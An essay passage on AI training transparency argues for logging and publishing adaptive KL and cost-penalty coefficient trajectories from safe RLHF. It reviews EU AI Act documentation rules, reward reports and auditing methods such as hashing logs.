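Frontier companies also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both from 2025, describe training in general terms and mostly cover evaluations of the finished models. Neither states a KL target, penalty coefficient or cost limit used in training, so readers can't tell whether the companies used adaptive coefficients.

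Only some academic papers, such as *Safe RLHF*, plot the multiplier. These plots are most informative when they also show the measured cost, the limit and any ceiling.

### What documentation rules require

The EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission can fine providers from August 2026.

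Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to describe training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them, "what the model is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. A cost limit or KL target plausibly counts as a key design choice. The annex doesn't mention coefficients or how they change over time, and "parameters" could refer to the model's weights instead of its training settings.

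The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a Model Documentation Form. Its entry on the training process closely follows Annex XI and calls for a general description of the main stages. A company could probably complete the form without stating any coefficients. Authorities can request more information, but they can get a coefficient's trajectory only if the company recorded it.

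*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a different kind of document, the reward report, which describes what a system optimises and the assumptions behind its design. Developers update it as the system changes. This format works well for recording targets and manual changes. For example, an entry could state that the developer tightened a cost limit from 0 to −3, explain why, and give the share of harmful responses before and after. Thousands of multiplier values would fit better in an attached data file.

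Public disclosure remains mostly voluntary. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that rates companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The questions changed between editions, so harder questions may explain part of the drop.

### Reasons to publish trajectories

The clearest reason to log and report coefficient trajectories is reproduction. Adaptive coefficients depend on the whole run, so a list of starting values may not be enough to repeat it, and the list may be wrong. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* mostly gives a gain of 0.2 for its KL controller, but RL4LMs, the library released with that paper, uses 0.1. The researchers may have changed the code between versions. A published trajectory would show which gain they used if the drift was ever far from the target,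 because β would then change twice as fast with the higher gain.

An auditor could also use a trajectory to check other records. Under the plain rule, if λ rises from 1.00 to 1.07 in one update with a step size of 0.035, the measured cost must have been 2 above the limit. If the cost log gives a different figure, one of the records contains an error or someone has edited it. This check doesn't work while λ is at a bound, and is much harder if the software uses Adam.

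The same arithmetic can reveal that someone relaxed a limit without announcing it. Suppose the cost holds steady at the limit of 25, so λ stays constant. If someone raises the limit to 30, λ starts falling by 0.175 per update even though the cost hasn't yet changed. With the trajectory, the accountability argument of Ramirez and colleagues therefore also applies to limits that a developer doesn't publish.

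These checks rely on the logs being genuine. A developer that wanted to hide a relaxed limit could fabricate the trajectory, although it would have to keep several records consistent.

### Objections to publishing

One objection is that coefficient values mean little by themselves. Spoor and colleagues found that the best multiplier depends heavily on the task, and Ramirez and colleagues point out that coefficients rarely transfer from one problem to another. Outsiders who learn that λ ended at 2 therefore can't tell whether the penalty was strong or weak.

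Publishing the standard deviations of the reward and cost alongside the penalty coefficient λ makes runs easier to compare. Multiplying λ by the standard deviation of the cost and dividing by that of the reward gives a number without units. If λ is 2 and the standard deviations are 3 for cost and 4 for reward, the result is 1.5, so a rise of one standard deviation in cost cancels a gain of 1.5 standard deviations in reward. Outsiders still can't tell from this number what the cost model counts as harmful, or how often it is wrong.

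Companies may also regard their settings as trade secrets. A good coefficient has some commercial value because finding one can take several training runs. This objection conflicts with the previous one, since a competitor can learn little from a value that means little without its context. The conflict largely disappears if the developer also reports the reward scale, the update rule and the measured costs, because the record then becomes useful to both auditors and competitors. Under the plain rule, a reader can calculate how far the cost was from its limit at each update from λ and the step size alone.

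The strongest objection to reporting coefficient trajectories is that tests of the finished model matter more. If a company has limited time for safety reporting, the public would learn more from a large test with independent judges than from a graph of λ. Evaluation results are also much easier for non-specialists to understand.

This is a good reason to put tests first, but logging takes so little effort that it barely reduces the time left for them. Trajectories can also help explain why a test failed.

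Requiring developers to publish trajectories could encourage them to flatten the curves if regulators or readers treated a flat curve as a sign of safety. They could do so by setting a low ceiling, plotting a long moving average or using a fixed penalty. A rule that required developers to keep trajectories would therefore be safer than one that set a standard for how they should look.

### Public targets and confidential trajectories

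One compromise is to publish the targets and the levels the finished model attained, and keep the full trajectories for auditors. Ramirez and colleagues argue that others can check and contest a stated level. They contrast this with a developer who allows a small fairness gap in a classifier to gain accuracy, then reports only the accuracy.

A useful public statement would give more than the average cost. For instance, a developer could state that it limited the average cost to −3, that the released model averaged −3.4 on 5,000 new prompts, and that human judges rated 2% of those answers harmful. Readers need the last figure because a cost of −3 has meaning only within the developer's own cost model. For drift, the developer could state the KL divergence per response, which reference model it used, and whether it ever reset that model.

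This approach also has to work for developers who don't use constraints. A company that trains with a fixed β has no KL target to report, but it can publish the coefficient and the resulting drift. A company that trains without a KL penalty can measure the drift once, after training, without running the reference model throughout.

Auditors would need the full log mainly when something looks wrong, such as when a released model exceeds its stated limit or a target changes between versions. They would also need some assurance that nobody had altered the log since training. When it releases the model, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the log, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the log was the original, and the developer wouldn't have to make the log public. The hash can't prove that the log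 was accurate when the developer made it.

There is less reason to withhold full trajectories from academic papers, which are meant to let others build on the result. The models are usually small, and researchers often release the code anyway, so the trajectories would be a modest addition. For commercial models, the compromise gives the public the figures it can best interpret and preserves the evidence that investigators might need. Its main weakness is that it depends on auditors who have both the right to request the logs and the expertise to read them.
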